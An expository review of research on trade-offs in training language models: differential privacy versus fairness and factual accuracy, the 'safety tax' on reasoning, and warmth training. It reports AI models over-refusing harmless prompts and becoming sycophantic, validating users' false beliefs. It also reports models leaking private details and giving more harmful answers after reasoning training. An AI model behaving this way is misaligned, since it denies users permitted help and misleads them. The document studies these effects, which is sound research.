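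Wasif and colleagues compared three ways to protect training data. With differential privacy, either each institution or the server adds noise. Homomorphic encryption lets the server combine encrypted model changes without reading them. Secure multi-party computation splits each change into pieces so that no single party sees the whole. They simulated 50 institutions and averaged the results of ten runs. One of their four datasets had 4,320 brain scans from healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease, or about 86 per hospital. They used one version in which every hospital had the same mix of patients and another in which some hospitals had mostly Alzheimer's patients and others mostly healthy people.

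In this study, "fairness" means that the model works about equally well for every institution. It does not cover differences between groups such as men and women.

Stanford HAI reports that in the Alzheimer's scenario, stronger privacy protection reduced accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, and missed diagnoses rose by 21.4% at hospitals with less data. Neither number appears in the main text of the published paper, which gives broader figures. With unevenly distributed data, noise increased the disparity between institutions by up to 20%. Homomorphic encryption kept the fairness measures within 5% of their original values but needed two to three times as much computation.

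The paper's detailed results are less clear than this summary. If noise were the main cause of unfairness, a looser privacy budget, which adds less noise, should make the model fairer. Wasif and colleagues loosened the budget from 2 to 8 with several training algorithms. With one of them, disparity fell by about two thirds on evenly distributed pictures of clothing, but it nearly doubled on evenly distributed pictures of handwritten digits and rose fivefold on unevenly distributed digits. They describe the changes on the digits as reductions, but their tables show increases. Disparity may have risen because the heavier noise under the tighter budget had made the model about equally bad for every institution, which counts as fair on this measure.

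Another problem with the comparison is that encryption protects against a different threat. It hides each institution's changes from the server, but the finished model can still reveal who was in the training data. On the evenly distributed digits, the membership inference attack scored between 0.21 and 0.33 against models trained with noise, and about 0.62 against models trained with homomorphic encryption, where a higher score means worse privacy. Wasif and colleagues' formula for this score cannot exceed 0.5, so the exact numbers are doubtful, but the difference is what one would expect from the two methods. Encryption may look fairer partly because it doesn't provide the protection that reduces fairness.

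They also found that reducing disparity can increase leakage. One setting makes the server give more weight to institutions for which the model performs badly. On the clothing pictures with homomorphic encryption, raising this setting from zero to its highest value almost eliminated the disparity but roughly doubled a leakage score, which measures how much one record changes what an institution sends. This makes sense because a model that learns more from an institution also depends more on that institution's records.

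Some of the accuracy loss looks avoidable. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026), a dissertation that also used Alzheimer's scans, found that accuracy was five to seven percentage points higher with noise that adapts during training than with noise of a fixed size, at an equivalent level of privacy. With three participating institutions, the best federated model was about as accurate as one trained on pooled data (81.4% against 80.2%). Keeping the data apart therefore caused little or none of the accuracy loss, which came from the noise.

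### Facts in language models

A language model that has learned too little can produce a page of convincing errors, whereas a classifier would just give the wrong label. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested whether private training makes such convincing errors more common.

The researchers chose GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, because its training data is public and stops in 2020, so they could check what it already knew. They fine-tuned it with and without differential privacy on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics, mostly products that did not exist in 2020, and 231 new articles on science. Several of the AI articles covered overlapping subjects, which gave a model trained with differential privacy some chance of learning about them.

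Ramesh and colleagues then gave each version of the model the title of an article and had it write the text. A second language model split the text into claims and checked them against the real article. FactScore is the percentage of claims that were correct.

| Version of GPT-J | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without differential privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
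| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

The private versions scored significantly lower than the ordinary fine-tuned version, except on AI topics with ε = 16, where the difference could be due to chance.

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score on AI topics by 4.8 points. With ε = 16 the gain was only 0.9 points, and with ε = 8 the score fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance. So private training mostly failed to teach the model new facts, but there is little evidence that it made the model less truthful. A version that Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned without differential privacy, using only Wikipedia articles GPT-J had already seen, supports this reading. It scored 30.3 on AI topics, below both private versions. Training a model to write encyclopedia articles without teaching it the relevant facts may be enough to cause some extra errors.

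Five computer science students also rated claims from 30 of the AI articles, comparing ordinary fine-tuning with private fine-tuning at ε = 16. In the 15 articles where both versions had higher FactScores, the average truth rating was 0.51 for the ordinary version and 0.43 for the private one. The share of claims that the real article supported fell further, from 0.54 to 0.32. In the 15 articles with lower FactScores, the truth ratings were similar, at 0.18 and 0.17, but support again fell, from 0.19 to 0.09. The students often disagreed with the automatic checker about whether an article supported a claim, so FactScore is only a rough guide, but the private model invented more by both measures.

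Ramesh and colleagues favour an explanation based on how the model chooses words. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The researchers counted how many tokens it took to cover 90% of the probability, and found that private models needed more, especially with tighter privacy budgets. For example, an ordinary model might give a company's real home city a probability of 70%, while a private one gives it 30% and spreads the rest over other cities. The private model would then usually name a wrong city, in a sentence that reads just as well.

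They reproduced the effect in a toy model that learned from word pairs. Of 25,000 possible statements, 2,000 were true, and the model saw a sample of 200. Adding more noise to its word-pair counts made it generate a larger share of false statements.

Private fine-tuning did not noticeably harm GPT-J's existing knowledge. The private and ordinary versions scored similarly on 250 articles from its pre-training data. Private fine-tuning made predictions flatter here too, but the candidate words stayed in the same order of likelihood, so the right word could remain the most likely one. On the new topics, the order also changed.

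A developer who relies on perplexity could easily overlook the problem. Researchers often judge private language models by this measure, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to real text. On the science topics, the private model often had lower perplexity than the ordinary one but produced fewer correct claims.

To test how often a private model must see a fact to learn it, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2, a smaller and older model, on facts about invented places. Without privacy protection, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. With ε = 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts even at that rate. These thresholds are rough because the experiment had only five facts at each frequency. But few facts in a hospital's records appear 900 times, and one that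 did would probably not be about a single patient.

The losses were larger when the privacy guarantee covered pre-training. VaultGemma, a Google model with 1 billion parameters, was pre-trained privately with ε = 2. It scored 43.2 on AI topics and 39.5 on science, compared with 51.9 and 50.4 for the ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size. On science it did no better than the largest GPT-2 model, which dates from 2019 and cannot have been trained on the articles. The comparison with Gemma 3 is less reliable than the one with GPT-J, because the models differ in more than privacy. Gemma 3 belongs to a newer family than VaultGemma, and a version of Gemma 2 that shares VaultGemma's training data mixture is twice as large.

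Some loss of knowledge is unavoidable under differential privacy, which exists to stop a model from learning what is in a single record. But the definition does not require a model to give a false answer instead of declining to answer. Ramesh and colleagues tried one method that allocates noise adaptively, and it did not help. They did not try training the private models to express uncertainty or decline to answer, which they expect could reduce the problem without eliminating it. Until someone tests this, the increase in hallucinations is best regarded as a side effect of current methods.

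### Stereotypes in language models

If private training weakens what a model learns from its data, it might weaken stereotypes too. Tenorio and colleagues tested this by comparing the ordinary Gemma 3 and Gemma 2 models with VaultGemma, which to their knowledge is the only publicly available language model with private pre-training.

Their first tests used sentence scoring, which compares the probability a model gives to a stereotyped sentence with the probability it gives to a similar one without the stereotype. A score of 50 means no overall preference. On CrowS-Pairs, which covers nine kinds of bias, VaultGemma scored 58, compared with 63 and 64 for the ordinary models.

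Results on WinoBias, a test about gender and occupations, suggest a reason. In one part, a model has to decide whom a pronoun refers to and may rely on stereotypes about who does which job. VaultGemma scored 50 on this part, and the ordinary models scored 59 and 62. In the other part, grammar alone determines the answer, and all three models scored about 62. Private training seems to have weakened learned associations between gender and jobs without affecting how the model handles grammar. The same weakening could explain why VaultGemma learned fewer facts, since models pick up both "nurses are women" and "Paris is in France" as associations from text.

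The improvement did not carry over reliably to the text the models wrote. On one set of prompts, the difference in how favourably VaultGemma portrayed men and women was under 1 percentage point, compared with about 4 and 5 for the ordinary models. On another set, the difference in emotional tone between texts about men and women was about 2 points for VaultGemma and 0.4 for the ordinary models.

Two other kinds of test revealed almost nothing because the models could not do the tasks. Given the COMPAS data on reoffending, each model predicted the same outcome for everyone, which earns a perfect score for equal treatment but is useless as a prediction. On three-option multiple-choice questions, VaultGemma was right 31% to 36% of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. A model that guesses shows no preference for stereotypes, so fairness scores need to be reported with accuracy scores.

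These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that privacy harms fairness, but they don't establish the opposite. Tenorio and colleagues cite earlier work in which private fine-tuning made stereotyped output more common. Their own fairness comparison has the same weakness as the comparison on facts, because VaultGemma has no otherwise identical counterpart trained without privacy protection.

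### Checking for bias requires sensitive data

Privacy and fairness can also conflict before any training begins. An auditor who wants to compare a tool's error rates for black and white defendants has to know which defendants are black. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) addresses cases where a law forbids discrimination by race while another rule restricts the collection of data on race. Its algorithms combine differential privacy with approximately equal error rates. Jagielski and colleagues found that the resulting trade-offs can be milder if the finished tool may use a person's group when it makes a decision, which many people would find objectionable. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, where this was strictly necessary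 to detect and correct bias and other data would not suffice. Providers had to restrict access to the data and delete them afterwards, which limited the harm to privacy, although they still had to hold the data for a while. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this exception beyond high-risk systems.

### From small models to frontier models

Differential privacy, by definition, limits how much a model of any size can learn from a single record. If a hospital privately fine-tunes a frontier model with a small privacy budget, the model is unlikely to memorize one patient's details.

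The size of the other losses is much less certain. The image classifiers learned from fairly small datasets, and the simulated hospitals had very few scans each, which makes noise unusually harmful. A frontier model begins fine-tuning with far more knowledge, and the experiment with invented facts suggests that this helps. Ramesh and colleagues found that GPT-2 needed fewer repetitions to learn a fact after ordinary pre-training than when it started from random weights. A 33-point loss of accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how much a frontier model would lose.

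Private fine-tuning is more relevant than private pre-training, which is not yet realistic for a company that wants the most capable model. VaultGemma, which was pre-trained privately, has 1 billion parameters and is well behind ordinary models of its size. Private fine-tuning on medical or legal records is realistic, but the results for GPT-J suggest that a model would keep its general knowledge and learn few of the rare facts in those records. A hospital could instead let the model look up a patient's file when a doctor asks about it. That avoids training on the file, although Ramesh and colleagues cite work in which privacy protection for this kind of look-up also increased hallucinations.

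Even the direction of differential privacy's effect on fairness is hard to predict. It made the face classifiers less fair, had inconsistent effects across institutions, and reduced stereotypes on some tests of a language model. Tenorio and colleagues tested only base models, and later fine-tuning or preference training could easily change a model's stereotypes more than differential privacy did.

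## Experiments that train language models to be safer or more agreeable

Training a language model to refuse dangerous requests can make it worse at algebra, and training it to use a friendlier tone can lead it to give wrong medical answers. Researchers have found both effects by testing the same models before and after training, but working out which part of the training caused them has been harder. The reasons are less obvious than with differential privacy, where some loss of knowledge is expected because the method deliberately restricts what a model learns.

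### The safety tax

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, which helps it with mathematics, programming and science. The safety tax is the loss of reasoning ability or usefulness that safety training causes. For reasoning, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it as

T = max(0, J_before − J_after)

where J is the model's average score on harmless reasoning problems. A fall from 60 to 53 is a tax of 7 points, and a rise from 60 to 62 is a tax of zero.

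Because the formula ignores improvements, it can produce a positive tax from noise alone. Suppose training has no real effect, but chance raises one model's score by 3 points and lowers another's by 3. The average change is zero, but the average tax is 1.5 points. Reporting each change with its sign is safer. The definition in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) has a bigger problem, because it describes a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, when inevitability should be tested by experiment.

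Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from an ordinary Qwen chat model. They trained it for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with refusals as the answers, and tried two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, which they created, the chain of thought is always "I should not answer this question!" The other set, from *SafeChain*, a 2025 paper on the safety of reasoning models, has long chains of thought about why to refuse.

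In their results below, AIME 2024 and MATH-500 are sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The last column shows the percentage of 1,000 harmful prompts that received a harmful answer.

| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
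| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

The DirectRefusal result is hard to dismiss because the model scored below the original chat model, losing more than reasoning training had added. The 7-point loss with SafeChain is less certain. AIME has only 30 problems, so a single problem moves the average by 1.1 points. If every question counts equally, the model's correct answers fell from 586 to 548 out of 728. That drop is probably more than chance, but it comes from one training run, and Huang and colleagues note that SafeChain's creators had seen reasoning improve on some tests.

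They also trained two other reasoning models of the same size on each dataset, measuring accuracy only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score of one of them, LIMO, by 8 points, but its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%, so the lower score can hardly be attributed to improved safety.

### Repeating the comparison in 2026

Later experiments found losses ranging from almost nothing to nearly 40 points. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of the s1.1 model on DirectRefusal and two other safety datasets, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. Sun and colleagues compared several existing methods on reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each score is an average over several tests, and the tests differ between studies.

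| Study | Reasoning model | Safety training | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | −39.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | R1-ACT | 57.8 | 21.1 | −36.7 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | STAR-1 | 57.8 | 40.7 | −17.1 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 68.4 | 47.0 | −21.4 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek distilled 7B | STAR-1 | 65.5 | 61.5 | −4.0 |
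| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek distilled 7B | Reinforcement learning | 65.5 | 61.8 | −3.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek distilled 14B | STAR-1 | 73.4 | 68.7 | −4.7 |

STAR-1 lowered one 7-billion-parameter model's score by 17 points and another's by 4. In the main comparison by Sun and colleagues, the largest loss from any existing method was 9 points, and one method caused no loss on their smallest model. They also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 using their own method for protecting reasoning. Its score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell only from 86.6 to 85.3, but they report no mathematics or programming scores for that model.

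Repeating the same training recipe can give different scores. Xie and colleagues repeated the DirectRefusal experiment on s1.1-32B with the same number of passes and the same learning rate. The GPQA score after training was 35.4, as in the first study, but the MATH-500 score was 74.4 instead of 48.8. This 26-point difference is larger than most of the taxes in the table, and it could come from the training run or from how each team ran the test.

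Test settings can distort the baseline too. Xie and colleagues limited each response to 5,000 tokens, including the chain of thought. The original s1.1-7B, a reasoning model, scored 28.7 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while a Qwen chat model of the same size scored 57.4. If the limit cut off s1.1-7B's reasoning before it reached an answer, its true ability was higher than its score, and the loss from safety training may be larger than these figures suggest.

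### Causes other than safety

The safer versions of s1.1-7B did not lose more reasoning ability, although they should have if safety itself caused the loss. All three versions averaged above 98% across three tests of refusal, but their losses ranged from 17 to 39 points. Their safety differed more on the harmful prompts from the 2025 study, where the R1-ACT version gave harmful answers 40% of the time and the STAR-1 version 17%. The R1-ACT version had lost more than twice as much reasoning ability as the STAR-1 version.

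Xie and colleagues suspect that the wording of the examples causes the drop in score. Most safety datasets contain text from another model, so training on them pulls a model away from its own way of reasoning. To test this, they had s1.1-7B restate the examples in its own words before training on them. With the restated DirectRefusal examples, it scored 48.7 instead of 18.5, and its average safety was only slightly lower, at 96.3% instead of 99.5%. Restating the examples recovered 21 points with R1-ACT but only 3 with STAR-1. This is good evidence that much of the drop comes from the examples, but the wording may not be the reason, because a model that restates DirectRefusal's one-sentence thought will probably also make it longer.

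The number of training examples also matters. As Xie and colleagues increased the number of DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. Ten examples were enough to teach refusal, raising average safety from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned their smallest model on 100 examples, its average safety score rose from 31 to 72.5 and its reasoning score fell by half a point. Most of the thousand examples in a typical dataset may therefore do more harm than good.

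However, training on ten examples made the model answer fewer harmless prompts. The original s1.1-7B answered all of those in XSTest, a suite of safe questions that sound dangerous, but the versions trained on ten examples answered only 30% to 52%. The version trained on the full R1-ACT dataset, which includes harmless questions with proper answers, answered 81%.

Over-refusal may account for part of the measured loss of reasoning, because a model that declines to solve an equation gets the same mark as one that solves it wrongly. Xie and colleagues found that their models relied heavily on stock phrases from the safety data when answering XSTest, and they think the same habit explains why the models' responses to mathematics problems shared so little wording with the original model's. Counting refusals and wrong answers separately would show how much reasoning ability the models had lost.

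Another useful control would be to train the same model on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short chains of thought. If its performance in mathematics fell just as much, the refusals would not be the cause. Huang and colleagues did not try this, so their experiment shows that training on DirectRefusal damages reasoning, but not whether safety has anything to do with it. Gradients that pull the weights in conflicting directions are another possible cause, but testing this would require evidence from inside the models.

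### Training for reasoning can weaken safety

Training a model to reason can also make it less safe. When the Qwen chat model was trained into the reasoning model s1.1-32B, its rate of harmful answers rose from 16.7% to 60.4%. The two other reasoning models gave harmful answers 50.7% and 29.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest that models that reason better give more harmful answers, but they had only three reasoning models, and the differences could equally reflect the data each developer used.

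In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared small open reasoning models with chat models from the same families. They grouped the reasoning models by training method: supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought, reinforcement learning with rewards for good reasoning, or distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a stronger one. These are some of their average results, in percent, where lower is better.

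| Measure | Chat models | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of the text | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped answers | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Refusals of ordinary ethics questions | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |

The trade-offs differ across the three methods. Distillation barely changed toxicity but doubled the rate of stereotyped answers. On one set of harmful prompts, it reduced the share that models resisted from 80% to 20%. It did improve privacy, however. When the prompt included examples of refusing to reveal personal details, chat models still revealed them 22% of the time, compared with 5% for distilled models.

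The fine-tuned models look more broken than unsafe. They refused most ordinary ethics questions, wrote more toxic text even when told not to, and answered almost no questions about the news correctly. Developers would not release such a model as a chatbot, so these figures probably overstate the effect of reasoning training on commercial chatbots. Some of the model pairs are also imperfectly matched. For example, Kini and colleagues compared DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model with the chat version of Qwen, but DeepSeek trained it from a mathematics version.

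Kini and colleagues propose that a model loses more of its good behaviour the further its output drifts from the original's. Their results fit this only loosely: on neutral prompts from the toxicity test, the distilled model they examined had drifted slightly further than the one trained with reinforcement learning, although distilled models were much less toxic on average. They describe the drift analysis as diagnostic, not causal.

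*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by testing four sizes of Qwen3 with thinking mode off and on, without changing the weights. The share of unsafe final answers rose in every size, by between 1.7 and 9.1 percentage points, although the rise in the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, could be due to chance. Writing out a chain of thought can therefore itself make an answer less safe. The effect is much smaller than the 44-point rise in s1.1-32B, which suggests that most of that rise came from changes to the weights.

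Those changes may have little to do with reasoning. Kini and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data was enough to weaken a chat model's safety. Training a model on thousands of mathematics solutions that include no refusals may simply cause it to lose what it had learned about when to refuse.

OLMo 3, whose developers released versions from each stage of training, supports this view. Latif and colleagues found that the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, compared with 3.9% for the finished chat version and 7.6% for the finished reasoning version. The chat and reasoning versions had different training data, so reasoning may not explain the gap between them, and the reasoning version was still far safer than the base model. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) warns that post-training and distillation may systematically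 weaken safety, but the three safest of the 32 open models in its comparison were reasoning models. Developers can evidently keep a reasoning model safe if they make safety a goal of its training.

### Preference training and the habit of saying yes

The most thorough experiment on preference training is now mainly of historical interest. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on a public dataset from Anthropic. Each item in the dataset has a prompt and two responses, one of which people preferred for being more helpful or less harmful. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned each base model on the preferred responses, then trained one copy of the fine-tuned model with RLHF and another with DPO. They tested the model at every stage.

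| Property | Average change | Stage with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising wrong actions | 31% better | Fine-tuning, with further gains from preference training |
| Agreement with stereotypes | 150% higher | Fine-tuning |
| Truthfulness | 25% lower | Fine-tuning |
| Leaks of private details | 12% higher | Preference training |
| Toxicity | Little change | Slight rise after fine-tuning, then a fall |

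These are relative changes. For example, the share of wrong actions that the models failed to recognise fell from 56.8% to about 39%. The paper's title attributes the losses to RLHF, but the two largest appeared mainly when the models learned to copy the preferred responses, before training involved any reward model or comparison of answers. A different set of preferred responses might have avoided them.

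Li and colleagues think the data taught the models to agree and comply. Helpful assistants usually agree with users, so a model that learns from them may also agree with a stereotype. The privacy test fits this explanation too. The model is given several people's phone numbers, told that phone numbers are private, and then asked for one of them, which a compliant model will provide. Differential privacy prevents a different problem, the leaking of training data, so the two kinds of privacy could easily move in opposite directions.

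The habit of agreeing may also explain the one clear improvement, a 31% gain on the ethics test. In that test, the model answers "Yes" or "No" to whether an action is wrong, and "Yes" is always correct because all 983 actions are wrong. In the stereotype test, the model answers whether it agrees with a biased statement, and "Yes" counts against it. A model that only learned to say "Yes" more often would therefore appear both more ethical and more prejudiced. Without some innocent actions in the ethics test to check for this, the gain is weak evidence of better moral judgement.

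Toxicity barely changed, which may be because of the dataset. Preferred responses were less toxic than rejected ones, but 5.7% of them still scored as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses taught the models some toxic language, and preference training then trained them to avoid the worse response in each pair.

Li and colleagues tried to trace the other changes to the data by estimating how strongly each training example had contributed to a model's new behaviour. For examples they had picked out as likely to be harmful, the estimates mostly matched what a person would expect. Li and colleagues suggest removing such examples. Retraining without them and finding less bias would have been stronger evidence than the estimates.

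They expected larger models to behave the same way, but their experiment provides little evidence about the effect of size because the learning rate also varied. This rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights during fine-tuning, was 50 times higher for the smallest model than for the two largest.

Results for newer models cover only parts of this experiment. DPO made OLMo 3 more sycophantic, as described earlier, and Latif and colleagues found that it also raised the rate of unsafe answers in both branches of the model. Before DPO, fine-tuning, which did most of the damage in 2024, had cut unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench from 39.0% to 3.0% in the chat branch. The same training stage can evidently help or hurt, depending on the training examples.

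### Training models to be warm

Companies increasingly give chatbots a friendly personality, partly because many people turn to them for advice and companionship. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether friendliness affects accuracy. The researchers collected real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same, and fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama-8b to OpenAI's GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

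The warm versions made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. They had been between 4% and 35%, and the average increase was 7.4 points.

Ibrahim and colleagues then added personal remarks to the questions. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 when the user showed admiration for the model. The gap widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France, and to 12.1 when the user also expressed emotion. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above most of these averages.

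This study has much better controls than the safety tax experiments. Each of the following tests addresses a different explanation for the errors:

- **General damage from fine-tuning:** the warm models did about as well as the originals on multiple-choice questions and school mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU.
- **Weaker safeguards:** warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates.
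- **Shorter answers:** the warm models wrote 734 characters on average instead of 877, but allowing for length only reduced the effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
- **Fine-tuning on these conversations in any style:** three models trained on cold, direct versions of the same replies ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer.

The last control is the most convincing. The cold models learned from the same conversations with the same training settings, so something about the warm style must have caused most of the errors. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports that simply instructing two of the models to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

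It is less clear which part of the warm style reduced accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues counted "validating language" as a feature of warmth, along with empathy and an informal tone. A model that learns to validate what users say will validate some false beliefs, but a model can say something kind before a correction without making the correction wrong. The cold replies don't separate the effects of these features because they removed all of them. The experiment therefore shows that one common way to make a model warmer reduces its accuracy, but it doesn't show that a kind model has to be less accurate.

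*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), which used instructions instead of training, offers some evidence that empathy can be separated from lower accuracy. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be constantly warm lowered its accuracy on trivia from 73.2% to 62.0%. A selective form of empathy gave the best trivia score of any instruction and kept accuracy on school mathematics within about one point of the original. On a Llama model, constant warmth halved accuracy on medical reasoning, from 43.4% to 21.7%, but raised mathematics accuracy from 39.0% to 64.6%, probably because the long instruction also helped the model organise its reasoning.

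Sycophancy was harder to remove, staying at 89.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 77.2% for Llama even with the best instruction. Instructions may be too weak to remove it. A better test would train a model on replies that are warm in tone but firmly correct the user's mistakes.

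## Evidence from inside models on why properties are linked

Comparing a model's answers before and after training can show that a side effect exists, but not what caused it. Sometimes the method makes the cause clear, as with the noise in private training, which hides both rare facts and small groups. To find the cause of most side effects in language models, researchers have to examine the model's weights, which are the numbers that training changes, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes for each piece of text.

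A pattern in these numbers usually fits several explanations, so researchers also need to change the suspected cause and see whether the side effect changes too.

### Conflicting gradients

Suppose loss A measures a model's errors in refusing harmful requests and loss B measures its errors in algebra. The gradient gA lists how fast loss A rises as each weight increases, and gB does the same for loss B. A training step on A moves the weights by −ηgA, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. To estimate the effect on either loss, multiply each weight's movement by that weight's entry in the loss's gradient and add up the results:

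change in loss A ≈ −η(gA·gA)

change in loss B ≈ −η(gA·gB)

Because gA·gA is never negative, a small step improves A or leaves it unchanged, but gA·gB can have either sign, so the same step can improve or worsen B. For example, suppose a model has only two weights, with gA = (3, 1), gB = (−2, 1) and η = 0.01. Then gA·gA = 9 + 1 = 10, so loss A falls by 0.10, while gA·gB = −6 + 1 = −5, so loss B rises by 0.05. If gB were (2, 1) instead, gA·gB would be 7 and training on A would improve B as well.

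All the harm in this example comes from the first weight. Moving it alone would lower loss A by 0.09 and raise loss B by 0.06, while moving the second weight alone would lower both losses by 0.01. A developer who knew where the conflict was could avoid it by moving only the second weight, but loss A would fall more slowly.

Researchers usually measure conflict between gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In the example it is about −0.7. Conflict is harder to see in real models because they have billions of weights, and with that many weights almost any two directions are nearly at right angles. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compared training gradients with the direction that would undo safety training, and found similarities of only about 0.006 even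 where significant correlations existed. A value near zero therefore does not rule out a conflict, since small effects can add up over thousands of steps.

The formula also describes only one small step. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) presents a theory in which fine-tuning gradually drifts into the directions that matter for safety. In this theory, the drift grows with the square of training time, so a measurement at the start could miss it.

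### Testing the gradient explanation

The most informative test is in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026). They studied attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on at each point. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about a thousand of them. They gave each head a conflict score by multiplying two quantities. The first was how strongly the head's safety and capability gradients opposed each other. The second was how much more the head mattered to capability than to refusal, which they measured by switching the head off.

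They then gave each model the same safety training several times, changing only which heads the training could alter. The table shows average scores over three runs, with capability listed first and safety second.

| Heads trained | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| A random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
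| The quarter with most conflict | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| The quarter with least conflict | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

In Qwen, training the high-conflict heads lowered capability by 22 points, while training the low-conflict heads lowered it by 4 and made the model safer. The difference in capability loss was also large in Mistral, although training the high-conflict heads improved safety more. In Llama the difference was only 5 points, and training the high-conflict heads did little worse than training random ones. Much of the loss therefore depends on where training changes the model, and the same gain in safety can come with very different losses of capability.

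It is less clear how much of this is due to gradients, because the conflict score combines gradient conflict with each head's effect on the model's performance. Cai and colleagues call gradient conflict "necessary but insufficient" for a head to be risky, since a head can have opposed gradients and hardly affect performance. A more direct check is to remove the conflicting part of each gradient during training. This also preserved capability, but Qwen and Mistral gained less safety.

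When Llama's safety training covered all attention heads, its score in school mathematics fell from 87 to 21. This drop may reflect a loss of step-by-step reasoning more than a loss of mathematical knowledge. In the two examples that Cai and colleagues print, a damaged model gives a number without any working, and one of the two numbers is right.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) better isolates the effect of gradient conflict by choosing the training examples. It fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples and measured how often harmful requests then succeeded. In one case, the rate was 83% with random examples and 54% with those that conflicted least with safety. But the rate stayed above 52% in every case, so gradient conflict worsened the damage but was not its only cause.

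Gradients may also explain why a model refuses harmless questions even when its training data include good answers to them. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured gradients in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Gradients from harmful prompts were similar to one another, so their effects accumulated. They were also more similar to the gradient for refusing a harmless prompt that sounds dangerous than to the gradient for answering it correctly.

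Each step that teaches the model to refuse a harmful request then changes the log-odds of refusing the harmless one by about

η(g·g_refuse − g·g_help)

where g is the average gradient from harmful prompts. Suppose the two products are 0.5 and 0.2 and η is 0.01. One step raises the log-odds by only 0.003, but 500 such steps raise them by 1.5, which makes the odds of refusal about 4.5 times as high. The correct answers in the training data have to overcome this push.

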